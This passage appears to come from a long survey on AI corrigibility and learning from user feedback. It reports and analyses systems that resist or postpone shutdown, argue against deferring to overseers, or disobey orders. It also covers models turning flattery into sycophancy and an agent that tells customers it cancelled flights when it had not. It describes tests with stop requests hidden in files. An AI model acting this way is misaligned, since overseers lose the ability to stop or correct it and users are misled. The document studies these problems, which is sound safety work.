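A value learner can also be uncertain about something that doesn't affect its choice. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Only the person knows whether θ is 0 or 1, and the two are equally likely, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. There is a one-in-ten chance that a programming error has changed the minus sign to a plus, in which case the robot calculates 2 or 54. Both are larger than 1, so the faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the person orders. It is still unsure about θ and may learn it correctly from her orders, but neither value would change what it does.

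Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no reason to respond to it. The disaster happens 5 percent of the time and reduces the average payoff by 2.5 units, more than the person can gain in the best case. If the designer hard-codes the robot to obey the switch, she can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it does something else. She then gets 1 unit from a sound robot and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average.

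The hard-coded switch fails if the robot can find a way around it. Carey tries two repairs. The first, a large reward for being switched off, makes even a robot that works properly shut down, so it does no work. The second, a reward equal to what the robot would otherwise have earned, keeps it from avoiding the switch only when doing so would leave it worse off. If the robot could gain even slightly by avoiding the switch, for instance by using its parts for something else, it would.

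Carey also found a gap in Milli and colleagues' trial period, in which a robot obeys at first and checks whether its model explains the orders. Suppose the robot's software treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. The person always orders the good one, so the robot's predictions look perfect and it passes the trial. Afterward it performs the bad one every time. If the good action was shutting down, the robot would permanently ignore orders to shut down.

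The incentive to defer can fail even without a programming error. After the 100 drafts, the email assistant wrongly put the odds that the user wanted short drafts at 6,200 to 1. Suppose that continuing is worth 1 unit if the user wants short drafts and −1 if not, and that stopping is worth 0. The assistant puts its own chance of being wrong at about 1 in 6,200. It then does better by deferring only if the user's chance of giving a mistaken order is lower than that, and hardly anyone is that careful.

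### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that uncertainty gives a system only a temporary reason to defer. Once it has learned all it can from watching people, it has no further use for their corrections. He calls this the problem of *fully updated deference*. A system that can foresee reaching that point may also have a reason to avoid being switched off first.

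Suppose a system has 100 tasks ahead and is unsure which of two wishes people have. Each task is worth 1 unit if the system pursues the right wish and −1 if it pursues the wrong one. It starts out considering the two equally likely and expects to know which is right after ten tasks. If people switched it off, they would do the tasks themselves and gain half a unit from each, or 50 in total. If it kept running, it would expect to gain nothing on balance from the first ten tasks and 90 units from the rest. It would therefore calculate that staying on serves people better, even if it treats their attempt to stop it as evidence about which wish is right.

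If the right wish is one of the two, the calculation may well be correct, so defenders of the uncertainty approach reply that the problem is a bad prior, which would spoil almost any design. But people want an off switch because the prior may be bad. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the worry with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favorite color. The AI is unsure only about which color people like best, so no amount of learning about colors will change its plan to make paperclips.

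Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, extends the argument to systems with good goals. If a system regards its goal as settled, the human power to overrule it lowers the expected success of almost any goal. A goal of protecting human welfare gives the system a reason not to hurt people, but not necessarily a reason to keep their veto effective. Clark accepts that the incentive reverses if the system is unsure of its goal and its overseers are rational enough, and that nobody knows how common it is for systems to regard their goals as settled.

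Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that these worries overlook how a request can change what a system prefers to do. His dog would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, a request to stop is evidence that continuing may end badly, and a system that cares at all about people's preferences may prefer to comply. Thorstad is discussing systems on the verge of an existential catastrophe, and he says that anyone who expects them to resist has to explain why they would be so confused or indifferent. For ordinary value learners, misspecification is one such explanation, because an assistant that is sure a message was a slip has no reason to take it as a warning.

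### What makes a command binding

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think a machine should accept correction because it is uncertain about what people want and treats their interventions as information. Without that uncertainty, it is likely to have a reason either to bypass its off switch or to switch itself off.

Carey wants the system to obey stop commands regardless of what it believes. People use a shutdown button when everything else has failed, so the button should work even if there is a serious error in the prior, the reward function or the list of actions. He proposes a small module, simple enough to verify, that watches for shutdown commands and overrides the rest of the system. The rest of the system should have no incentive to remove the module and a slight incentive to keep it.

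*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) formalizes this view. A *corrigible* system lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi's system scores its options separately on deference, keeping the off switch usable, truthfulness, caution and the task itself, with weights ensuring that no gain on the task can make up for a loss of deference. The deference score doesn't depend on an estimate of what the person wants, so the guarantee holds even if the person is irrational. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) similarly aims to provide a method for making a system accept updates whatever its goal, even one unrelated to human wishes.

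Obedience doesn't guarantee good results. Nayebi proves that a system can be corrigible and do net harm, or be beneficial without being corrigible. His design guarantees a benefit only if the person switches the system off whenever that is the better choice and being off does no harm on average. Thorstad adds that some methods for preventing resistance make systems less useful. One method trains agents to have no preference about how long they run, so in a small test world they choose at random between a short run and a longer one that could earn more coins.

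According to a third view, a system that knows better than the person giving an order should sometimes refuse it. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, takes guide dogs as the model, because trainers teach them to refuse an order to walk into traffic. On this model, a machine should keep standing goals such as the handler's safety, work out what the handler is trying to do, and check whether the handler's plan conflicts with those goals. If it does, the machine can suggest an alternative, ask, or, as a last resort, override the order. Mirsky adds that research should start where people and machines share aims, and that designers should define clearly when a machine may act alone and should keep ultimate control. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (2026), drawing on earlier research, adds that a machine must be able to understand and obey orders before it can usefully refuse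 one.

### A child at the wheel and an owner with a reason

Suppose a self-driving car is taking a small child to preschool, and the child grabs the controls. Under the first view, the car ignores the child because it is nearly certain that it should keep driving safely and the child's choices are close to random. That is the right result, but the car would also ignore an adult it modeled as erratic. In a contrasting case from Milli and colleagues, the owner takes over because the car is going too fast in the snow, and the car should certainly give way.

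A rule that every command binds would let the child control the car. Its supporters can reply that only commands from authorized people should bind, but then the car has to identify who is giving them. The third view handles this case best, since the car has a good model of the danger. It also helps to separate stopping from steering, because if the child presses a stop button and the car pulls over safely, the result is usually just a delay.

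Suppose an owner stops a robot lawnmower because a neighbor's baby has just fallen asleep. The robot tracks grass height and obstacles but has no representation of noise. Under the first view, it may conclude that she pressed the button by mistake, since none of the wishes it can consider explains the command. It would obey for the right reason only if its designer had made it assign some probability to reasons it can't represent. Under the second view, it stops without needing to explain the command.

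The answer is less certain under the third view. Mirsky reserves overriding an order for preventing harm or failure. Stopping a lawnmower hurts nobody, so a well-designed robot should obey an order to stop. But a robot that wrongly believed stopping was dangerous would refuse, however good the owner's reason.

A guide dog that refuses to cross a road stays where it is, so the handler can still decide what to do next. A machine that refuses to stop takes that choice away. It therefore makes sense to let a system question orders to proceed but have it treat an authorized person's order to stop as binding.

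Some machines can't stop safely at once, so the designer has to specify in advance how they should stop. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) describes an agent that is told to shut down while painting a car and reasons that it might spill paint if it obeys immediately. Putting the lid on the can is reasonable, but an agent that decides for itself how much to finish first can postpone stopping indefinitely. In Biyani and colleagues' tests, one model confirmed that a shutdown request was genuine and still postponed shutting down because its finished work was "unsubmitted".

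### Obeying a command without learning from it

The lawnmower can stop when told to without changing its beliefs about what the owner wants. It then can't use its doubts about her as a reason to keep mowing, because it obeys the stop command regardless of those doubts. It also doesn't conclude from the command that she has come to like long grass.

Learning from a command without obeying it is more dangerous. Neth points out that a system can value information without deferring. Suppose Alice gives the wrong answer 2 percent of the time and Rob holds the more confident belief from the table. He has no objection to hearing her answer, but he will book the hotel whatever she says.

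Obeying without learning also has a weakness, because a robot that expects meaningless interruptions may plan around them. Suppose a mowed lawn is worth 10 units, and the owner has a 10 percent chance of stopping the robot before it achieves anything. If the robot treats a stop as uninformative, the risk lowers the expected value of mowing by 1 unit. The robot could then do better by mowing at three in the morning, when the owner is asleep, as long as working in the dark lowered the value by less than 1 unit, and it would still obey every command it received.

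The robot therefore has to plan without considering what it loses when interrupted. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a similar approach to learning by Orseau and Armstrong, which treats an interruption as an outside force that temporarily changes the robot's behavior. With suitable learning methods and limits on how often people interrupt, the robot learns what it would have learned without interruptions, so it doesn't learn to avoid the owner. But indifference isn't quite enough, because a robot could still gain slightly by reusing the switch's parts, as in Carey's example. He and Nayebi therefore also give the system a reason to keep the switch working.

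Learning nothing from the stop would also waste information. If the owner stops the mower at two o'clock three days in a row, the mower's model is probably missing something. The robot can count each unexplained stop as evidence that its model is wrong, without treating it as evidence for any particular wish. Enough unexplained stops would trigger the fit test, and the robot could then ask her why she keeps stopping it.

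A system can also question a command without refusing it. The robot in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) sometimes asks for confirmation in case an order was a mistake, but it always obeys eventually. As people become more error-prone, it may ask more often at first, then less often because their confirmations also become less reliable. Asking first suits an order to delete files. When told to stop, however, the system should stop first and ask afterward, since a delay could allow the damage the person was trying to prevent.

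### Commands from the wrong person, and commands that conflict

If a system must obey stop commands, anyone who can fake one can halt it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to people with legitimate authority, from a submissive one, which obeys anyone. According to the paper, designing corrigible agents that still resist misuse is an unsolved problem.

Biyani and colleagues measured both kinds of failure. They removed the signature check and hid stop requests in files and query results that the models read while working. The models should have ignored these requests, but Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of the 32, while Qwen 3.8 27B stopped for none. On the same tasks, Gemini failed to comply with only 4 percent of genuine but unsigned requests, and Qwen with 47.5 percent. DeepSeek V4 Pro, however, did fairly well on both tests, stopping for 5 of the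 32 hidden requests and failing to comply with 6.7 percent of the genuine ones. With only 32 hidden requests per model, the exact rates are uncertain.

Letting models check signatures reduced Qwen's failures on genuine requests to 11.7 percent and those of Anthropic's Fable 5 from 23 percent to zero. But models didn't always obey a command when they knew who sent it. In sessions recorded from real developers, 61 percent of the failures came after the model had received confirmation that the request was genuine. Some of these may have been clerical errors, since in about 18 percent of all failures in those sessions the model agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing. A signature also proves only that someone had the right key, which could have been stolen or used by its owner while drunk.

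Genuine commands can also conflict. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* notes that a developer, an employer and a user may all have a claim on the same agent, and that deciding whose interests come first is partly a governance question. Where pausing does little harm, a designer can let any authorized person's order to stop override anyone else's order to continue. That rule suits a hospital system less well, because one person's mistaken stop could harm a patient. It also doesn't help when an employer tells the email assistant to keep a record of every draft and the user tells it to delete them. Someone has to decide in advance whose order counts for which kind of action, because an assistant that tried to infer this from behavior would again be relying on its model of the people involved.

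## Learning from users' ratings and reactions

The email assistant in the earlier examples learns from one person's edits, but companies with large chatbots usually pool many people's reactions, such as thumbs-up ratings, emoji and follow-up messages, to train one shared model. Developers fit a *reward model*, which predicts how well people will receive an answer, and then train the chatbot to give answers that score highly. Such a system keeps no explicit list of possible wishes, but it still relies on a human model, namely the assumption that people react well to what they want.

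### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this tendency to tell people what they want to hear *sycophancy*.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also thinks the ratings probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favor agreeable answers. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not report an experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from that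 of the other changes, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed.

OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compares a small group of users' reactions to the new version with other users' reactions to the old one, and users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response. By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

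A fit test probably wouldn't have caught this, because users did give those ratings and a reward model could have predicted them accurately. The A/B test was a weak check because it used ratings, side-by-side choices and usage, which are much like the evidence behind the new reward. If people reward flattery during training, they will probably reward it during the test too.

OpenAI would have had a better chance of catching the sycophancy if it had asked a sample of users a week later whether they still thought the advice was good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In the shopping study by Liang and colleagues, ratings of one chatbot fell sharply once buyers knew the outcome. OpenAI could also have looked separately at people who were angry or about to make a rash decision, since Williams and colleagues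 found that a good average can hide serious harm to a small group.

The testers' unease was the one warning that didn't depend on users' approval. OpenAI now says that it was wrong to override it, and that it will block releases over such concerns even when A/B tests look good. The threshold for refusing to update, which weighs the harm of updating wrongly against the harm of waiting, supports this policy. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, so a false lesson could do a lot of harm, whereas delaying a change of personality by a few weeks would do little.

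### How a slight bias becomes a strong one

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how training can turn a small bias in people's ratings into a large one in a model's behavior. Suppose that before training, a model agrees with a user's false belief 20 percent of the time and otherwise corrects it. If raters prefer the agreeing answer to the correction 60 percent of the time, a Bradley–Terry reward model will score agreement higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

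Developers usually train the chatbot to earn more reward while penalizing it for moving too far from its original behavior. In the ideal case, the result is

P(answer after training) ∝ P(answer before training) × exp(k · reward)

where k sets how hard the training pushes. (Shapira and colleagues call it β, which has another meaning here.) Each unit of k multiplies the odds of agreeing by 1.5. The model therefore agrees 27 percent of the time at k = 1, 65 percent at k = 5 and 94 percent at k = 10, although the raters' preference never changed from 60 percent. A model that agreed only 1 percent of the time before training would reach about 7 percent at k = 5, so a model that is confident of the facts is better protected.

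Some developers instead have the model write several answers and keep the one with the highest reward. If every answer that agrees with the user scores even slightly higher than every answer that corrects them, the size of the gap no longer matters, because an agreeing answer is kept whenever there is one. If each answer has a 20 percent chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one of 16 agrees is 1 − 0.8¹⁶, or 97 percent.

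Raters can also choose agreement more often than not without causing this problem. Suppose one correction in ten is unusually good, and raters prefer an agreeing answer to those only 5 percent of the time, but to ordinary corrections 56 percent of the time. They then choose agreement in 51 percent of comparisons. But the average reward is about 0.08 higher for correction, because the reward model uses log-odds, which give more weight to the raters' strong preference for the unusually good corrections. Light training would then make the model agree less.

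Shapira and colleagues tested how common the bias is, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. On those questions, choosing the highest-scoring answer from larger samples made the model more sycophantic, and on the rest it made the model less so, as the theory predicts.

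They also derive a correction, which subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that prevents training from increasing agreement is

λ = (1/k) · log(m₁/m₀)

where m₁ is the average of exp(k · reward) over agreeing answers and m₀ is the same average over correcting ones. If m₁ is smaller than m₀, no penalty is necessary. In the example with 60 percent, λ is 0.41, which exactly cancels the raters' bias and leaves agreement at 20 percent. Shapira and colleagues prove that this changes the result of ordinary training as little as possible, but they didn't test it. They cite earlier experiments by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement did reduce sycophancy. The method also needs a reliable way to detect agreement and to know which beliefs are false, and a model under strong training may learn to exploit the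 detector's mistakes.

They suspect that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the question also rates the answer, because someone with a misconception will prefer an answer that shares it. Thumbs-up ratings from a chatbot's own users are all of this kind. Nobody has yet tested the conjecture, but a developer could do so by having other people rate a sample of the same answers.

### Limiting the weight of ratings

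A developer can give user ratings less weight in training. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a case where this helped. Developers trained a chatbot to earn "Love" reactions, which users had often given to affectionate goodbyes, so the chatbot began to say goodbye too much. The word "bye" appeared in 0.72 percent of answers before this training, 2.0 percent when the reactions had a moderate weight and 2.8 percent when they had a high one. Only the high weight produced answers that repeated the word over and over.

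Meta was more cautious with the models behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) say in *CharacterFlywheel* that users' reactions remained noisy even after extensive filtering. They therefore took their main reward from trained annotators, and used predictions of thumbs-up reactions and continued conversation to select training examples.

Nie and colleagues also now treat disagreement between two reward models, one based on internal conversations and the other on public ones, as a sign of overfitting. When they tested the twelfth version of the chatbot, the public reward model scored its answers higher than the previous version's 70.7 percent of the time, but the internal one did so only 43.7 percent of the time. In an A/B test, the share of people using the chatbot hardly changed, and the amount they used it fell by 2.9 percent. The team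 now tries to keep the win rate near 60 percent and below 65. The next three versions did better.

This check detects a model that has learned to get high scores from the reward model instead of pleasing users. It wouldn't detect a model that pleases users in ways they later regret, because Nie and colleagues measured success by how much people used the product.

Their data also show how quickly such evidence can go out of date. A reward model they trained on comparisons up to September 2024 predicted 61 percent of annotators' choices in live chats from the same period, but only 50 to 51 percent in three later batches, about the same as guessing.

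### What silence means

Most users don't react at all, and a developer has to decide what their silence means. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, assume that a user copies an answer only if they like it and are also inclined to copy things. If p is the chance that they like an answer and t is the chance that they are inclined to copy it, then

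P(liked | not copied) = p(1 − t) / (1 − pt)

Suppose people like 70 percent of answers and never copy the ones they dislike. If they copy 90 percent of the factual answers they like, there is a 19 percent chance that they liked an uncopied one. If they copy 5 percent of the casual replies they like, the chance is 69 percent, so not copying a reply is almost no evidence of whether they liked it. A system that treated every uncopied answer as a failure would wrongly learn to avoid casual conversation.

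Wang and colleagues train a model to estimate p and t and correct for the difference. They prove that the correction is unbiased if the estimates are right. But the data directly show only how often people copy, which depends on p times t. A copying rate of 35 percent could mean that people like 70 percent of answers and copy half of those, or that they like half and copy 70 percent of those. The method therefore needs a further assumption to separate p from t. Wang and colleagues tested it by simulating copying from datasets with known ratings, so it is unclear how well it would work with real users.

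Their model also assumes that nobody reacts positively to an answer they dislike. People often do, out of politeness.

### Small models that learned every night

Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, tested what happens when a system learns from such reactions for weeks or months. He used language models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone. Each day a model attempted 30 tasks. Each night it trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted, and the updated model was used the next day. Kongsilp completed 127 of these runs, which lasted from 14 days to a year in most experiments.

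Most of the runs used WebShop, a simulated online store where the model has to find and buy a product that fits a request. Kongsilp compared five judges. The scores below are out of 100 on shopping tasks the model never trained on. An untrained model scored about 13.

| Judge | How it decides | Average score after 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | Uses the store's own score for the purchase | 63 |
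| Stated verdict | Knows which kind of reaction the user chose to give | 42 |
| The model itself | Reviews its own attempt | 27 |
| The model itself, with the user's words | Reviews its attempt and the user's reaction | 23 |
| Separate reader | Reads only the request and the user's reaction | 40, 23 and 45 in three versions |

The true outcome is an upper bound because a deployed system rarely knows it. The first four scores come from one experiment and the reader's from three later ones, in which some other conditions also differed.

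When the model judged itself, it improved for about a week and then declined. Kongsilp continued five runs with the user's words for a year, and they ended with an average score of 5. A run judged by the true outcome ended at 61. He also tried three ways to protect what the model had already learned, but none stopped the decline.

The separate reader is a second small model that never trains during a run, so the learner can't influence its judge. It can accept an attempt, reject it or abstain. The first version worked fairly well with simulated users who reacted plainly to the outcome. Kongsilp then introduced users who behaved more like people, including some who gave up politely. One of them asked for loafers, and the learner bought nothing. The user replied "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left, and the second version of the reader gave this reaction the highest possible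 score.

Three of the five runs with that version fell to between 0 and 3 on the first day and never recovered. Each had learned from one to three polite give-ups on its first night. The other two runs reached 55 and 57, close to the upper bound.

The third version first checks whether the user gave a clear verdict on the result, then classifies the verdict. It abstains when the user offers thanks for trying, is sarcastic, hedges or stays silent. On recorded reactions, it misclassified 1.0 percent of give-ups and polite complaints as success, compared with 15.8 percent for the second version. But it also recognized fewer plain acceptances, 59 percent instead of 70. Kongsilp designed it after seeing the earlier failure, and its instructions include an example almost identical to the loafers reply, so this comparison somewhat overstates its performance.

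Four of the five runs with the third version scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks. The fifth collapsed after learning from a single give-up. The other four then fell to 36–44 on day 30 and 9–22 on day 60, by which time the reader was no better than self-judging. Failures made up only 2 to 10 percent of what these four runs learned from, but the runs accepted only about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 for runs judged by the true outcome. This shortage may explain the decline, although runs with even fewer lessons had held up for two weeks in an earlier experiment. To test this, Kongsilp suggests limiting the true-outcome judge to two lessons a day.

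### Thanks for work that nobody could check

The shoppers in WebShop knew whether they had received the right product. Kongsilp's last experiment used τ²-bench, a customer-service test in which the customer sees the conversation but not the company's database. So an agent can tell the customer that it has canceled a flight when it hasn't, and the customer will sincerely thank it.

The reader interpreted these customers correctly, but 80 percent of the conversations it accepted were failures. With the larger model, the share of test tasks completed fell from 23 percent to 4 percent in 30 days. It is unclear how much of this drop the false lessons caused, because completion also fell, to 13 percent, in the runs judged by the true outcome. About three quarters of the lessons in those runs came from airline tasks, and the models got worse at other kinds of task. With three runs for each judge,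 the difference between 4 and 13 percent isn't statistically significant. The difference was clearest on airline tasks, where the models ended up completing 2 percent when judged by the reader and 35 percent when judged by the true outcome.

Before these runs began, Kongsilp had compared the reader's verdicts with the true outcomes of 292 conversations. On retail tasks, the reader accepted 50 percent of successes and 6 percent of failures. On airline tasks, it accepted 6 percent of successes and 30 percent of failures, so a satisfied customer was evidence that the agent had failed. One likely reason is that the agent should refuse some airline requests, and a customer who gets a forbidden refund is happier than one who hears that the rules don't allow it.

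Even the retail figures can produce many false lessons if the system usually fails. If s is the share of tasks that succeed, and the reader accepts a fraction a of successes and f of failures, then

share of failures among lessons = (1 − s)f / [(1 − s)f + sa]

With a = 0.5 and f = 0.06, about half of a model's lessons are failures if it succeeds 11 percent of the time, but only about 7 percent are if it succeeds 60 percent of the time. A weak system therefore needs a stricter reader than a strong one, even though it also has fewer successes to learn from.

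Across 97 of the two-week WebShop runs, final scores tended to be lower when failures made up a larger share of the lessons. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orderings. Part of this correlation is circular, because a model that has collapsed produces mostly failures for the judge to accept. The first night gives a fairer comparison, since every run started at about the same level. In seven of the 20 runs with a separate reader, the model learned from a failure that night, and six of those runs ended with scores between 0 and 3. Only one of the other 13 ended below 28, and that run had no accepted lessons.

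All the users were simulated, and larger models may be less fragile. The models also learned something quite basic in WebShop. When training used the true outcome to score their attempts, they went from buying something on 19 percent of tasks to 99 percent, but the products fit the requests no better than before. A collapsed model had mostly stopped buying anything. More complicated skills might be harder to destroy in one bad night of training, or harder to learn from so few examples.

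### The dispute over feedback in chat logs

Kongsilp's worst failures came from misplaced approval. Several other groups have studied complaints and corrections in logs of real conversations and disagree about how useful this feedback is.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, used logs from two public collections. They found that praise was rare and sometimes misleading, since some users praised a chatbot for answering harmful requests that it should have refused. They then took answers that users had complained about and had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write new ones. In one condition it saw the complaint, and in another it saw only the original request. They trained smaller models on the new answers and tested them on two benchmarks. These are the results for one of the models, Vicuna-7B, with data from WildChat, a collection of everyday conversations:

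| Training | MT-Bench (short questions) | WildBench (longer, harder requests) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Encourage praised answers, discourage criticized ones | 6.15 | 24.3 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| New answers to requests that led to complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| New answers that use the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Using the complaints gave the best result on short questions and the worst on hard ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that users already state clearly what they want in WildBench requests, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes follows those requests less closely. Some of the noise may also have come from their method of finding feedback. On conversations they labeled completely by hand, only 61 percent of the messages the method flagged were feedback, and it found 36 percent of all the feedback.

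Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the feedback is good and the evaluations are at fault. They introduced errors into 2,000 answers and asked two models to revise them with and without feedback. The larger model fixed 95.6 percent of the errors with feedback that explained the solution and 86.3 percent without it. On 1,000 real conversations, feedback raised its success rate from 70 to 89 percent and the smaller model's from 26 to 53 percent.

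They then had a language model judge the revisions, as researchers often do. They looked at cases where only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem, so the judge should always have preferred it. For the larger model's revisions of real conversations, the judge preferred it 34 percent of the time. The judge often favored improvements in style instead, and it did especially badly on errors that a similar model couldn't fix without help.

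This is good evidence that correct feedback helps a model revise an answer, and that an automated judge may fail to notice, but weaker evidence that users' feedback is correct. In the artificial examples, the program that introduced each error also wrote the feedback, so the feedback was accurate by design. In the real conversations, a revision counted as successful if it addressed the user's feedback, which favors a model that was given that feedback. Human checks of those results also agreed poorly with the automated ones (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

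Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) train a model directly on users' follow-up messages in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*. After the user replies, the model calculates how likely it would have been to write each word of its answer had it known the reply. Training then makes a word more likely if knowing the reply raises its probability, and less likely if knowing the reply lowers it. For example, if a user asks for a more formal email, "Hey" becomes less likely. If the user changes the subject, the probabilities hardly change, so the model learns almost nothing.

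Kleine Buening and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 14,000 real conversations, mostly chosen because they contained feedback. The model's score rose from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, and from 83.9 to 85.0 on IFEval, a test of following exact instructions. With conversations chosen at random, the gains were smaller and performance on math and coding fell slightly. They acknowledge that their method can't tell honest feedback from an attempt to manipulate the model.

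These results conflict less than they seem to. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested whether feedback improves the answer it refers to, while Liu and colleagues tested whether it improves answers to new questions. Only 47.9 percent of the real feedback that Don-Yehiya and colleagues examined would apply to everyone who asked the same thing. For example, a user's request to make a pasta recipe vegan is a good correction to that recipe, but a model shouldn't learn from it to make every recipe vegan. Liu and colleagues left differences between users to future work, so their models may have learned many personal requests as general rules.

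Disagreement remains about the judges. When Liu and colleagues' reward model couldn't see the complaint, it preferred the answers that used the complaint only 19 percent of the time, which a biased judge could explain. But it still preferred them only 48 percent of the time when it could see the complaint. Kleine Buening and colleagues report gains on IFEval that are harder to attribute to a judge's preferences, because a program can check whether the test's instructions were followed. Those gains are small, however.

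An experiment could settle the matter by using real conversations with results that can be checked, such as code that has to run. Researchers would keep only the feedback that applies to everyone and train three copies of a model: one with the feedback, one without it and one with feedback shuffled between conversations. They would then score all three on whether their code works on new tasks. If the copy trained on real feedback did best, Don-Yehiya and colleagues would be right that earlier evaluations had missed the value of feedback. If it did no better than the others, feedback would be useful mainly for fixing the current answer.

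Such an experiment should also include cases where users thank the model for work that failed. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that their method ignores irrelevant replies, but a polite "thank you" is relevant. They also note that their model sometimes treats even a change of subject as mildly positive. Kongsilp's results suggest that small errors of this kind could grow if the model trains on them every night.

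### Accepting, discounting or dropping a reaction

A reaction is worth learning from if it is much more likely after good work than after bad work. A developer can measure this on a sample of cases with known outcomes by dividing the reaction's rate after successes by its rate after failures. For the reader's verdicts in Kongsilp's experiment, the ratio was about 8 on retail tasks and 0.2 on airline tasks. A combined ratio would have hidden this difference, so the developer has to measure each kind of task separately.

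If the ratio is high, the system can accept the reaction. If it is only somewhat above 1, the system should give the reaction a small weight and limit the total weight of all such reactions, because thousands of users can share the same bias. If the ratio is near 1 or below it, the system should ignore the reaction. It shouldn't treat thanks as a complaint, because a ratio from a small sample may be wrong, and the ratio can change when the system changes.

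Many reactions can be sorted before anyone measures anything. For the email assistant, the rule might work like this:

| Reaction | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|
| "The meeting is on Tuesday, not Monday" | Correct the draft and accept the fact for this user |
| "Too casual for this client" | Accept it for this client, but don't apply it to other users |
| "Perfect", after the user has read the draft | Accept it as evidence about tone and length |
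| "Perfect", about figures the user hasn't checked | Drop it as evidence that the figures are right |
| Thumbs-up for a reply that agrees with the user | Discount it, and ask again later in a sample of cases |
| "Thanks for trying" | Drop it |
| No reaction | Drop it, unless users nearly always react to this kind of draft |

*User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that treats words such as "thanks" in the user's next message as approval and words such as "redo" as a complaint, but automatically gives them less weight if the message seems to be about something else. Without that safeguard, its estimates of users' preferences drifted badly. The safeguard wouldn't help when a user politely gives up, because that message is still on topic, so the system would also need to check whether the user was judging the response.

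The ratios need to be measured again after each round of training, because a chatbot trained on thumbs-up ratings may learn to earn them without giving better answers. One chatbot, for example, learned to say goodbye because doing so earned "Love" reactions. Bad answers would then get a thumbs-up more often than before, and a weight that was right before training would be too high.

A strict rule also leaves the system with little to learn from, which may be why Kongsilp's best runs faded. Developers can fill some of the gap with evidence from outside the reaction, such as verified outcomes. Kongsilp proposes learning from what users do next, because someone who gives up politely doesn't buy anything, and a customer who thanked the agent may later return the product. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) offers some support for combining sources. In its tests, feedback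 from users' behavior improved an agent's recommendations, and corrections made in conversation improved its handling of users' concerns. The assistant can learn from a stored "perfect" if the client later confirms that the figures were right.

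## Inferring a user's wishes from conversation and memory

Training on ratings changes a chatbot for everyone who uses it. An assistant can also adapt to one person without further training, because a language model's answer depends on all the text it receives. If a user has shortened two drafts in the current conversation, both edits are part of the model's input when it writes the third.

Many assistants also carry information from one conversation to the next. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) divides this into three steps. The system extracts short notes from a conversation, such as "prefers short emails". When the user returns, it retrieves the notes that may be relevant and inserts them into the text the model reads. Some systems instead condense a user's whole history into a profile.

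### Notes without a likelihood

A Bayesian email assistant has a list of hypotheses, a likelihood for each, and a record of the evidence, but a language model that reads the note "prefers short emails" has none of these in a form anyone can inspect. Nobody has specified how often the user would accept a short draft if the note were false. The model also has no stated β and no learning rate η that a designer could lower.

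The note also looks the same whether it is based on one remark or on 100 drafts. If the system reduced 60 acceptances and 40 edits to "prefers short emails", it would lose the 40 edits, which were the main sign that the hypothesis fits badly. A designer who wants to test the fit has to keep the original record.

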